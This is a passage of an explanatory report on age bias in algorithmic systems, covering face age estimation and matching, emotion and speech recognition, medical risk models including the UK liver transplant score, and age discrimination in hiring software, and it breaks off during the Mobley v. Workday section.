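Age estimation has become more accurate overall. NIST reports that the lowest mean absolute error on the same collection of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in its 2014 test to 3.1 years by May 2024. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that errors and gaps between demographic groups were still falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026.

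But a better average doesn't guarantee better results for older people. Several developers have submitted more than one algorithm, so successive versions can be compared on the same photographs. The errors are again in years.

| Developer and versions | Error at 50 | Error at 85 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberLink, 000 to 001 | 4.2, then 3.1 | 5.6, then 6.2 |
| Czech Technical University, 001 to 002 | 4.6, then 3.1 | 8.4, then 6.6 |
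| Czech Technical University, 002 to 003 | 3.1, then 3.0 | 6.6, then 9.7 |
| Dermalog, 001 to 002 | 4.0, then 4.5 | 7.8, then 8.0 |
| Idemia, 001 to 002 | 3.2, then 3.5 | 3.6, then 3.4 |
| Incode, 000 to 001 | 3.9, then 4.3 | 7.2, then 4.0 |
| Innovatrics, 000 to 001 | 2.9, then 3.6 | 10.7, then 8.0 |

In five of the seven comparisons, the errors at 50 and 85 moved in opposite directions. The third Czech algorithm was slightly better than the second at 50, but its error at 85 was 3 years larger. A buyer who upgraded based on results for middle-aged people would have got a worse system for the oldest-old.

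Developers of age-estimation software have little commercial reason to focus on older people. Recent laws require websites and shops to check that customers are old enough, and developers serving that market gain nothing by distinguishing an 80-year-old from a 90-year-old. The main accuracy table in the 2024 edition of NIST's evaluation covers people aged 18 to 24.

### What a wrong age costs

Even a very large error in these age checks does an older person no harm. Under a common policy, Challenge 25, people pass if the software estimates their age at 25 or over, and everyone else must show proof of age. An 85-year-old estimated to be 66 still passes. Errors matter near the threshold. A 26-year-old estimated to be 23 has to show an identity document, and a 17-year-old estimated to be 26 can buy alcohol.

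Older people can be disadvantaged when age-estimation software fails to give an estimate. Jumio's algorithm failed to process 1.3 per cent of the photographs of 45-year-olds, but 7.9 per cent at 85 and 9.7 per cent at 89. If an adults-only website used this algorithm and offered no other way to prove age, it would lock out nearly one in ten 89-year-olds. This problem is avoidable, since most of the 18 algorithms processed almost every photograph at every age.

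Underestimating age also causes errors when researchers use the software to label data, as in the audits of face collections described earlier. If a program estimates that the average 80-year-old is 65, an auditor will count too few people over 65.

### Matching a face to an identity

Face-matching software takes two photographs and produces a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software treats them as showing the same person. It can make two kinds of error:

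- A false non-match means that the software fails to match two photographs of the same person. She might be unable to unlock her phone, pass through an airport gate or log in to her pension account.
- A false match means that the software matches photographs of two different people. A stranger might get into her account, or the police might mistake her for a suspect.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches. Most systems use the same threshold for everyone, which works equally well for all ages only if scores are distributed the same way in every age group.

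NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures false matches in face recognition by comparing good-quality portraits of different people who have the same sex, region of birth and age group. The oldest of the five age groups is over 65. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false match.

At such a strict threshold, a small difference in scores can cause a large difference in errors. Suppose the scores for pairs of younger strangers follow a bell curve. The threshold must then be about 4 standard deviations above their average to give 3 false matches per 100,000. If the scores for pairs of older strangers are half a standard deviation higher on average, the same threshold gives about 22 false matches per 100,000, seven times as many.

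The risk grows when software searches a whole database for a face. If each comparison is independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

where N is the number of people in the database. With the rates above and a database of 1,000 people of similar age, the chance is 3 per cent for a younger person and 20 per cent for an older one. It would be lower for an older person if the database contained mostly young people, because false matches come mainly from faces that resemble each other. An older person therefore faces a higher risk in a database of pensioners than in one of students. NIST cautions that some search software doesn't work by independent comparisons, so the formula doesn't apply to all systems.

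False match rates can differ greatly between groups. In one test, NIST searched 1.6 million border photographs for people who were not among them. It set the threshold so that the software would return a false match for 0.1 per cent of men aged 30 to 45. At that threshold, the rate ranged from 0.04 to 3 per cent across 14 combinations of sex and age, from 12-year-olds to people over 60.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) examined errors by age, sex and origin in an earlier generation of algorithms. It found more false matches among elderly people and children than among middle-aged adults.

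NIST traces the two kinds of error to different causes. Differences between groups in false matches occur even with excellent photographs, and the agency names too few examples of a group in the training data as one possible cause. False non-matches depend heavily on image quality. One of NIST's examples is a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people, so it photographs their faces at an angle. The same would presumably happen to someone who stoops or uses a wheelchair. Moving the camera would help that person even if retraining the software did not.

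A tester could separate the effects of age and photography by photographing older and younger people with the same camera, at eye level and in the same light. If the gap in false non-matches disappeared, the cause would be the way people are usually photographed. NIST's current summary can't be used to test this, because it compares false non-match rates by region of birth, not by age group.

### Reading emotions

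Emotion classifiers label a photograph or video frame with an emotion such as "happy" or "angry". They rely on patterns that muscles make in the skin, and age changes those patterns. An older person may always have a crease between the eyebrows that a younger person might have only when frowning, so the software could mistake a face at rest for an angry one. Looser skin may also make small movements harder to detect.

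Kim and colleagues (2021) tested four commercial emotion classifiers on the faces of young, middle-aged and older adults. Stypińska and Franke report that all four were least accurate for the older adults and most accurate for the young. The study also found that some classifiers had improved over time for one sex or the other, but that the differences between younger and older people had persisted.

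Kim and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too many young adults. That is plausible, but the results would look much the same if older faces were simply harder to read. All four classifiers showed the gap, so one company's mistake is unlikely to explain it, but the companies may have used similarly skewed data. More recent evidence, including the 2026 comparison of expression recognisers described earlier, does not settle the question either.

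Asking people to label the same photographs as the software would help show how much of its age gap is due to the faces themselves. Suppose people correctly name the expression in 90 per cent of young faces and 80 per cent of old ones, while the software manages 85 and 65 per cent. The 10-point gap for people suggests that older faces are harder to read. The other 10 points of the software's 20-point gap would be specific to the software, and better training might remove them. The viewers should be of all ages, because students may have little practice in reading older faces.

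The labels can also be wrong. Test photographs often show people posing an expression on request. If older volunteers pose "disgust" less vividly than younger ones, the software will appear to fail at reading older faces when the difference is in how the volunteers posed. This would be measurement bias, and the results might not apply to spontaneous expressions.

An employer or care home that relied on such a classifier could mistake an older person's neutral expression for hostility or unhappiness. The person would have no easy way to find out, because the software reports the label to the employer or care home.

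### Finding facial landmarks in people with dementia

Many programs that analyse facial expressions first locate landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, then use the distances between them to measure how the face has moved. One medical use is to detect pain in people with advanced dementia, who may be unable to say that something hurts.

Taati and colleagues (2019) tested this first step on 86 people aged 65 and over, 42 of whom had dementia. According to Chu and colleagues, a physiotherapist guided the participants through exercises to find positions that caused pain. People then marked the landmarks on the images by hand so the researchers could compare them with the software's.

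The study measured accuracy with the normalised root-mean-square error. For n landmarks, this is

error = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n] / size of the face

where each d is the distance between the software's point and the hand-marked one. If the measure of face size is 200 pixels, an error of 5 per cent means that the points are typically about 10 pixels off. Squaring the distances gives extra weight to a single badly placed point.

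The researchers tested an older method, the active appearance model, and a neural network called a facial alignment network. Before any adaptation to people with dementia, the active appearance model had an error below 5 per cent in 87 per cent of the images, and the neural network did in about 90 per cent. With a stricter limit of 4 per cent, both succeeded in only 65 to 70 per cent. The failure rate therefore ranges from about one image in ten to one in three, depending on how much precision the next step needs. The 5 per cent limit could be too loose for detecting a slight tightening of the lips.

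Every participant was at least 65, so these figures don't show whether the software works less well for older people than for younger ones. The study was designed to examine the effect of dementia among people of similar age. Comparing young adults with nursing home residents would have mixed the effects of dementia with those of ageing. Extra images of people with dementia improved only the older of the two methods, so a shortage of such images can't be the whole explanation.

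If the software misplaces the facial landmarks, it may miss a sign of pain or raise a false alarm. Missing a sign is probably worse, since the patient may have no other way to ask for treatment.

### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. It uses both the sounds it detects and the likelihood that certain words follow one another. Ageing changes the pitch of the voice and can make it hoarse or shaky. Many people also speak more slowly and pause for longer as they age.

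The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

Suppose someone says "please call my doctor before ten tomorrow morning" and the software transcribes it as "please call my daughter for ten tomorrow". It has substituted "daughter" for "doctor" and "for" for "before", and deleted "morning". That makes three errors in eight words, a word error rate of 37.5 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the software inserts many words that nobody said.

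Word error rate counts every word error equally. Leaving out "please" counts as much as changing "doctor" to "daughter", although only the second error would send a call to the wrong person. Two groups can therefore have the same rate but suffer different consequences.

Counting deletions, substitutions and insertions separately can help to identify the cause of speech recognition errors. If a voice assistant stops recording during a long pause, it misses the rest of the sentence, so most of the errors are deletions. If it misrecognizes words spoken in a hoarse voice, more of the errors are substitutions. The developer may only need to make the assistant wait longer to fix the first problem, but fixing the second may require recordings of additional older speakers.

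Stypińska and Franke cite a study by Werner and colleagues, which found, in agreement with earlier research, that several speech recognisers had more difficulty with older adults. Such a gap could come from the physical effects of ageing, a lack of older speakers in the training data, or several things that merely tend to accompany age.

One of these is dialect. In the hypothetical example below, age itself does not affect the software's accuracy, but older people are more likely to speak a dialect that the software recognizes less accurately.

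| | Younger speakers | Older speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate for standard speech | 10% | 10% |
| Word error rate for dialect | 20% | 20% |
| Share who speak the dialect | 20% | 60% |
| Overall word error rate | 12% | 16% |

The 4-point gap is real, because the software still works less well for older people, but recordings of older people who speak the standard variety would not close it. The developer needs recordings of the dialect, which could come from speakers of any age. The gap may also be a cohort effect that shrinks as today's younger people grow old.

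Illness creates a similar problem, because strokes and Parkinson's disease are more common in old age and can make speech hard to understand. A test that includes many people with these conditions will exaggerate the difficulty of recognising healthy older voices, but one that leaves them out will miss the people for whom the software works worst. The best solution is to report results separately for people with and without these conditions. Choosing only older speakers who sound old, as was done for the 2026 test set described earlier, can also exaggerate the effect of age.

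Recording conditions also complicate comparisons of speech recognition between age groups. An older person may sit further from the microphone or have a television on in the background, while younger volunteers may record themselves with headsets. A fair comparison would have people of all ages read the same sentences in the same room with the same microphone. A second test in people's homes would show how much their usual conditions add to the errors.

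Even this design would not show whether the errors come from speech that is harder to recognize or from a lack of training data. To find out, researchers could also ask people to transcribe the recordings. If careful listeners make no more mistakes with older voices than with younger ones, the words are clear enough and the problem is in the software. Recordings of people who spoke in public for decades would also be useful, because researchers could compare the same person's voice at 50 and at 80. The dialect would mostly stay the same, although researchers would have to allow for improvements in microphones.

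How much a speech recognition error harms the speaker depends on how the text is used. Correcting a dictated message takes time and patience, but someone who has fallen and asks a voice assistant to call for help may not be able to try again.

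## Medical models: when risk rises with age

A speech recogniser works equally well for everyone if it makes as few mistakes with old voices as with young ones. Equal performance is harder to define for medical models because most diseases become more common with age. A model that predicts heart disease should give older people higher scores on average, and even if every score matches the person's actual risk, the model's mistakes will fall unevenly across ages.

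### One threshold, unequal errors

Suppose a hospital offers a test to everyone whose predicted risk of a disease is above 15 per cent, and the risk scores are calibrated at every age.

| | 1,000 younger patients | 1,000 older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Score 5% (not flagged) | 900 | 300 |
| Score 20% (flagged) | 100 | 500 |
| Score 60% (flagged) | 0 | 200 |
| Have the disease | 65 | 235 |
| Sick but not flagged | 45 (69% of the sick) | 15 (6%) |
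| Healthy but flagged | 80 (9% of the healthy) | 480 (63%) |

The software misses most cases among younger people and wrongly flags most healthy older people, even though it treats any two people with the same risk identically. The missed cases come from 900 younger people who each have a low risk but together account for 45 of the younger group's 65 cases.

To see why calibration and equal error rates conflict, suppose a developer did equalise the errors, so that the software flagged 70 per cent of the sick and 10 per cent of the healthy at every age. Among the younger patients, it would flag about 46 sick people and 94 healthy ones, so 33 per cent of those flagged would be ill. Among the older patients, it would flag about 165 sick people and 77 healthy ones, and 68 per cent would be ill. The same flag would mean twice the risk in an older patient, so no single risk figure attached to it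 could be right for both groups. The general rule is

odds that a flagged person is ill = odds of illness in the group × (share of the sick who are flagged / share of the healthy who are flagged)

With equal error rates, the fraction in brackets is 7 for both groups. The odds of illness are 65 to 935 in the younger group and 235 to 765 in the older one, so the results must differ. They would match only if the disease were equally common in both groups or the software never flagged a healthy person.

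The hospital could keep the calibrated scores and use a different threshold for each group. Raising the older patients' threshold to 30 per cent would cut their false positive rate from 63 to 10 per cent, close to the younger group's 9 per cent. This change would spare 400 healthy older people a needless test, but the hospital would miss 100 more older people who have the disease. The hospital would also test a 40-year-old with a 20 per cent risk but not a 75-year-old with the same risk.

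That refusal is hard to defend if the test helps both patients equally. A threshold of 15 per cent implies that missing a case is about 5.7 times (85/15) as bad as doing a needless test. If the test is a biopsy that could seriously harm a frail patient, her frailty, rather than her age, may justify a higher threshold.

A well-made model can therefore have unequal error rates, but calibration alone isn't enough to show that a model is useful. A score that gave all 1,000 older patients a risk of 23.5 per cent would also be calibrated, and the hospital would test all of them. An auditor also has to check how well the score separates sick from healthy people within each age group.

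### Missed disease in chest X-rays

The best-known audit of this kind is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained neural networks on each of three public collections of chest X-rays, and on all three combined. The networks received only the images, not the patients' ages, and each used one threshold for everybody. One of the labels was "no finding", meaning that the X-ray shows none of the diseases on a list. The researchers measured how often the networks gave this label to patients who did have a disease. If a hospital used such software to decide whom doctors should see first, those patients would have to wait.

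| Collection | Images | Share aged under 20 | Share aged over 80 | Age group missed most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 371,858 | 2.2% | 7.0% | Under 20 |
| CheXpert | 223,648 | 0.9% | 16.0% | 20 to 40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 6.1% | 1.0% | Over 80 |
| All three | 707,626 | 2.4% | 8.9% | Under 20 |

Younger patients were worse off in two of the three collections and in the combined data. The exception, ChestX-ray14, comes from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses it is studying. Its test set also has few X-rays of people over 80, and only 37 of those are labelled "no finding", so the result for that group is uncertain.

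A shortage of training data may explain part of the pattern. In MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, the age group with the fewest images also had the most missed disease. In CheXpert, the most missed disease was among people aged 20 to 40, who supplied 13 per cent of the images, even though people under 20 supplied less than 1 per cent.

Groups whose disease was missed more often generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the networks wrongly labelled people in these groups healthy, rather than making more errors of every kind. But in the hospital example, a perfectly calibrated score produces the same pattern. Far fewer of the under-20s in these collections were ill, so part of the gap could come from applying one threshold to groups with different risks. Comparing the networks' scores with the actual rate of disease at each age would help to show how much. The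 researchers argue that the gap matters whatever its cause, because a sick person labelled healthy may go untreated.

The networks missed a larger share of the sick people among younger patients. However, a "no finding" label was less reliable for older patients, who were more likely to be ill despite receiving it.

Newer models also have large age gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, tested a model that learns from images and text together. On the MIMIC X-rays, the gaps were especially large between people over 80 and people aged 18 to 40. Among women, the rates of missed disease in the two groups differed by about 20 percentage points. Each group had more than 25,000 X-rays, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Again, the group with the lower rate of missed disease had the higher rate of false alarms.

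Among the recent audits described earlier, Erdman and colleagues' audit of heart X-rays found that young children were worse off, while Raumanns and colleagues' audit of skin-cancer models found that older patients were. Imaging models have no consistent bias against older patients, and a hospital can't use the results for one type of scan to predict how a model will perform on another.

### How the UK liver score ranks patients

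The clearest case of a medical algorithm that disadvantages younger people is the UK's system for allocating donated livers. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that, until 2018, the UK offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre gave priority to its patients with the greatest need. A national scheme then began allocating most livers from donors who had died of a brain injury.

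The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, describes three goals that the health service considered. Giving each liver to the sickest patient would prevent deaths on the waiting list, but some of those patients would not live long afterwards. Giving it to the patient likely to live longest with it would leave more of the sickest to die. As a compromise, the service chose to give each liver to the patient whose life it would extend the most.

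To rank patients, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score from 28 facts about the donor and the recipient, including the recipient's age. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score as the difference between predicted survival with a transplant and predicted survival on the waiting list. Both predictions cover only five years, so the score is in effect

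benefit = expected days alive in the next five years with the transplant − expected days alive in those five years without it

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose five years because they had no ready data on longer survival. This limit can change which of two patients ranks higher. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without it and 12 years with it.

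| Years counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 7 years | 9 years |
| 20 | 17 years | 11 years |
| Whole life | 27 years | 11 years |

A transplant would give the younger patient far more extra life than the older one overall, but only half as much within the first five years. If both patients would outlive the period the score counts after a transplant, it favours whichever of them would die sooner without one. In this example, the developers would have to count more than 14 years to put the younger patient first.

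The real predictions work in much the same way. Narayanan and colleagues point out that most groups of patients are predicted to survive about 4.5 out of a possible five years with a transplant. The score therefore mainly measures how soon someone would die without one, although it was supposed to improve on the old system by also accounting for survival after the operation.

### Warnings, findings and changes

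A patient group foresaw the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It told the health service that a five-year limit would understate the benefit to younger patients, and that a younger patient who dies loses more years of life. A 2019 paper for NHS Blood and Transplant's liver advisory group warned that the new scheme might disadvantage some groups of patients.

The transplant service first revised the score because of a fault in how it treated patients with liver cancer, which Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) criticised in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Narayanan and colleagues recount that the software predicted a patient would survive longer on the waiting list with cancer than without it, all else being equal. For about three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. The service updated the calculations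 in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on a 31-year-old patient who had learned by accident that the score existed. She found that doctors could not override it and that she had no way to appeal. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

Attia and colleagues examined age directly in a 2024 study quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by patient charities. The researchers modelled scores from the records of 1,808 patients at the Scottish transplant unit, using synthetic data for some details. The table gives the median for each group. UKELD is the measure of disease severity that British doctors used before the new score.

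| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients scored nearly twice as high, although their disease was no more severe by this measure. Three quarters of the younger patients scored 1,095 or less, while three quarters of the older ones scored 1,116 or more. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer when their disease was too mild to meet the usual minimum for joining the waiting list, while many younger patients had to be severely ill to score as high. These results support the specialist's main point, though he stated it in more absolute terms.

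The predictions could still be right. A 65-year-old may well die sooner than a 35-year-old with the same blood results, and if so, giving her the liver first prevents a death while the younger patient can still wait. After the scheme began, death rates on the waiting list became more equal across ages, and fewer people died soon after joining the list. But the forecasts of survival without a transplant are hard to check. Doctors try to operate on the sickest patients first, so there is seldom a record of how long those patients would have lived without one.

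NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, shows mixed results. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Afterwards the figure ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. The ages of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors did change significantly, but the ages of people joining the list did not, so a change in who needed a transplant is unlikely to be the reason.

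The score governs only some transplants. Of about 6,600 transplants from dead donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years, roughly a third went to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer through the ranking. Urgent cases and children have separate routes, and doctors at each centre choose who gets a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped. Some doctors have used those livers to help patients whom the score disadvantages. PSC Support, which represents people with a liver disease typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties (primary sclerosing cholangitis), wants centres to keep this freedom until a fairer system is in place.

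Waiting can also harm patients who survive. One patient in the charities' statement, who received a transplant at 39, waited more than three years and became too ill to work. Neither the five-year score nor a count of deaths on the list includes such harm.

The transplant service reviewed the scheme in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report, lists recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, base the score on need, look for ways to include quality of life, and let patients appeal. The service's medical director announced in his bulletin for December 2025 and January 2026 that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of Attia's co-authors, would help lead the changes (Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*).

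Removing age from the score might not fix the ranking. Other inputs, such as blood results, could act as proxies for age, and the five-year limit would still favour people likely to die soon. Narayanan and colleagues prefer collecting better data or setting an explicit target for the ages of recipients. They also observe that public descriptions of the score list its inputs prominently, although what a model predicts often matters more for fairness than which inputs it uses.

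### When the label is wrong

The liver score predicts a real outcome, even if it is the wrong one. In other medical data, the recorded label may be false, and several features of old age make this more likely.

Past undertreatment can lead a model to underestimate older patients' needs. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older patients are equally ill and would benefit equally from a treatment that costs £10,000. Doctors give it to 80 of the younger patients and 40 of the older ones. A model that uses spending as a measure of need will rate the older patients' need at half that of the younger ones, because spending on them averages £4,000 each instead of £8,000. An auditor who compared the model's predictions with actual spending would find them perfectly calibrated. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study that found a similar error by race, in an American algorithm that underrated the needs of Black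 patients because it predicted spending instead of need.

Treatment also changes how dangerous an illness looks in the records. A model once rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely than others to develop complications. These patients did have fewer complications in the data, because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could do without intensive care, it would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients safe.

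With age, a model could instead overestimate risk. If a hospital rarely admits 90-year-olds to intensive care, its records mostly show how they fare without it. A model trained on those records may predict that they will die whatever doctors do. If the hospital then uses that prediction to ration intensive care, the prediction will be self-fulfilling, as critics feared with the Austrian job-seeker model.

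Older people's symptoms can also differ from the textbook description. They are more likely than younger people to have a heart attack without chest pain, or an infection without a fever. Suppose 400 older people arrive at a hospital breathless but without chest pain, and 40 of them are having a heart attack. If doctors recognise only 20 of these, the records will show a risk of 5 per cent instead of 10. A model that learns from the records and flags everyone above 8 per cent will flag none of the 400. An auditor using the same records would count 20 missed heart attacks instead of the true 40.

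Having several illnesses at once causes a different problem. An old patient may be breathless from both heart failure and lung disease, but a data set with one diagnosis per hospital stay records only one of them. A model that correctly detects the other condition will appear to be wrong.

The "no finding" label can hide errors of this kind. If software has a 60 per cent chance of detecting each abnormality on an X-ray, independently of the others, it will miss everything in 40 per cent of patients with one abnormality but in only 6 per cent of patients with three. Older patients, who tend to have more abnormalities, will seem to get better results. Yet the software will still miss 40 per cent of their abnormalities, including some that need treatment. This could partly explain why Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues mostly found that disease was missed less often in older patients, though they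 did not test this explanation.

The researchers question their own labels. Software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group of patients. If radiologists overlooked a disease, the label was wrong too, so the measured error rates probably don't account for all the missed disease.

### The WHO's claims and the evidence

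The World Health Organization argues in its policy brief *Ageism in artificial intelligence for health* (2022) that medical AI could harm older people. Its central claims are that training data often leave older people out, that models can repeat past discrimination on a larger scale, and that data sets too often treat later life as a single stage.

Older people are underrepresented in some kinds of medical data but not all. Clinical trials often exclude them, but the chest X-ray collections don't have a general shortage of them. People over 60 supplied 41 per cent of the images in MIMIC-CXR and 55 per cent in CheXpert, though only 24 per cent in ChestX-ray14. The WHO's inference that a model trained mainly on younger people may give older people wrong diagnoses is reasonable where the data do come mainly from younger people, but in most public collections of medical images the missing patients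 are children.

The evidence is stronger for the claim that data sets group older people too broadly, as the open-ended top brackets described earlier show.

The claim about past discrimination is plausible, and the examples of wrong labels show how it could happen. The brief cites evidence that age often determines who receives certain procedures, but it doesn't identify a medical model that learned to undertreat older people as a result. Stypińska and Franke, writing a year later, found too little systematic evidence to show how automated decisions in health care affect older adults as a group. They suspected a harmful effect mainly because such systems have discriminated by income, health and employment status, which are closely related to age. The X-ray audits since then have measured errors in tests, not outcomes for patients whose hospitals used the software.

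The WHO also warns that a system for rationing care could be "inherently ageist" if it counts quality-adjusted life-years, which are years of life weighted by health. Such a system favours people with more years left, so it usually ranks the young first. Whether that is unjust depends partly on the whole-life arguments discussed at the start, since everyone who grows old has also been young. A system's stated aim may not reveal whom it favours. In the UK, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more years of life from donated livers as one of its aims, yet the five-year limit moved older patients up the ranking.

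The WHO suggests collecting extra data from older people where they are underrepresented. This could help with a dataset like ChestX-ray14, where people over 80 supply 1 per cent of the images. It would not correct for missed heart attacks or treatments that doctors never offered, because the additional records would contain the same errors. The WHO also wants older people to have the right to contest an AI system's recommendation. The liver scheme supports this proposal, but many of the patients who needed such a right there were young.

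## Hiring software and job advertising

Employers use software at several points between advertising a job and filling it. An advertising platform chooses who sees the vacancy, a filter removes applications that fail certain conditions, and a ranking tool puts the rest in order. Age can enter at any of these stages:

| Stage | Explicit rule | Proxy for age | Learning from the past |
|---|---|---|---|
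| Advert delivery | Show the advert only to people aged 25 to 36 | Show it to people interested in student life | Show it to people like those who clicked on similar adverts |
| Filter | Reject everyone over 60 | Reject anyone with more than seven years' experience | Reject anyone whose learned score is low |
| Ranking | Deduct points for age | Put recent graduates first | Put people who resemble current staff first |

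Hiring software often rejects applicants automatically and, as in face matching, a strict cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and older applicants average 0.3 standard deviations less than younger ones. If the cut-off lets through half of the younger applicants, 38 per cent of the older ones pass, an impact ratio of 0.76. If it lets through only 10 per cent of the younger applicants, 5.7 per cent of the older ones pass, and the ratio falls to 0.57.

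Small disadvantages also multiply across hiring stages. If the impact ratio is 0.90 for seeing the advert, 0.90 for passing the filter and 0.90 for ranking high enough, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.73.

### Recovering age without a birth date

Many employers don't ask for a date of birth, but a résumé usually reveals roughly how old someone is. Most people who finished a bachelor's degree in 1995, for example, were born around 1973, so they were about 53 in 2026. A developer can delete graduation years, but weaker clues to age remain.

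In this hypothetical example, a quarter of applicants are 50 or over, and the résumés contain three clues:

| Clue | Share of people aged 50 and over | Share of younger people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15 years of listed experience | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| A dated job title, such as "typist" | 15% | 5% | 3 |
| An email address from a provider popular in the 1990s | 40% | 20% | 2 |

Before looking at the résumé, the odds that an applicant is 50 or over are 1 to 3. If the clues are independent within each age group, each one multiplies the odds by its ratio:

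odds = (1/3) × 4 × 3 × 2 = 8

Someone with all three clues therefore has about an 89 per cent chance of being 50 or over, compared with about 5 per cent for someone with none. The true figures would be less extreme because real clues overlap, since most people with a dated job title also have long experience.

A model can use these clues without calculating anyone's age. Suppose recruiters invited 30 per cent of younger applicants but only 15 per cent of equally good applicants aged 50 and over. A model trained on their decisions will predict an invitation rate of about 17 per cent for people with all three clues (0.89 × 15 + 0.11 × 30) and 29 per cent for people with none. It reproduces most of the recruiters' bias without using dates of birth. It also predicts the lower rate for a 45-year-old who has all three clues, and the higher rate for a 55-year-old who changed careers recently and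 has none.

Deleting every clue would often make the software worse at its job. Fifteen years of experience may well make someone a better engineer.

### What the American age law prohibits

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA), the law behind the Karlo case, covers employers with at least 20 staff. Its protection starts at 40, so it doesn't help a 35-year-old whom an employer considers too young. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that the act lets employers favour older workers over younger ones.

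Besides disparate-impact claims, which need no proof of intent, workers can claim disparate treatment, meaning that the employer treated them worse because of age. The distinction matters for proxies. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), which concerned a 62-year-old fired shortly before he would have qualified for a pension, the Supreme Court held that acting on years of service is not the same as acting on age, even though the two usually go together.

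An employer that uses graduation years as a proxy for age still discriminates intentionally. But if a model gives applicants with early graduation years lower scores because past recruiters hired few people like them, the discrimination may be unintentional. A rejected applicant would then usually have to claim disparate impact.

An employer can defeat an impact claim by showing that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age. Pospis Law's *EEOC Issues Final Rule on the “Reasonable Factor Other Than Age” Defense* (2012) explains that the employer must prove this and cannot use the defence for a practice that uses age itself as a limit. An employer might argue that a test of recent programming skills is reasonable even if fewer older applicants pass it.

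Courts disagree about whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims. These claims rest on a clause that forbids employers to classify "employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of age. Two federal appeals courts concluded that the clause protects only people who already work for the employer.

Two hiring cases involved proxies for age. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2016), the company's guidelines for screening sales applicants favoured people two or three years out of college and discouraged hiring those with eight to ten years in sales. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer applied for a job that required at least three but no more than seven years' experience, and the company hired a 29-year-old.

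Courts that take the opposite view point out that an applicant is an "individual" and argue that a law against age barriers in employment would make little sense if it ignored barriers to getting a job. If the narrower reading prevails, an applicant rejected because a model learned a proxy for age may have no federal age claim, because it is so hard to show that anyone intended the result.

### iTutorGroup

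In 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, sued iTutorGroup, a group of companies that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. Applicants had to give their date of birth, and according to the EEOC, the companies programmed their software in 2020 to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One woman applied again with the same details except for a more recent date of birth, and iTutorGroup offered her an interview.

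According to the EEOC, iTutorGroup's hiring software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. In 2023 the company settled the case for $365,000, an average of at most about $1,800 per applicant, and agreed to adopt new policies and training. It denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the facts.

The alleged rule required no machine learning, only a program that compared a date with a cut-off, although people often describe this as the first American settlement over AI in hiring. Because the rule was so simple, two applications were enough to expose it. A learned score is much harder to test this way. If software lowered an older applicant's chance of an interview from 10 to 7 per cent, a tester would need about 1,350 applications at each age to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

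### Mobley v. Workday: the claims

A major American lawsuit about learned bias in hiring concerns Workday, which makes software that employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its software since 2017 and that employers rejected him every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another application was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he says matched the contract work he was already doing there.

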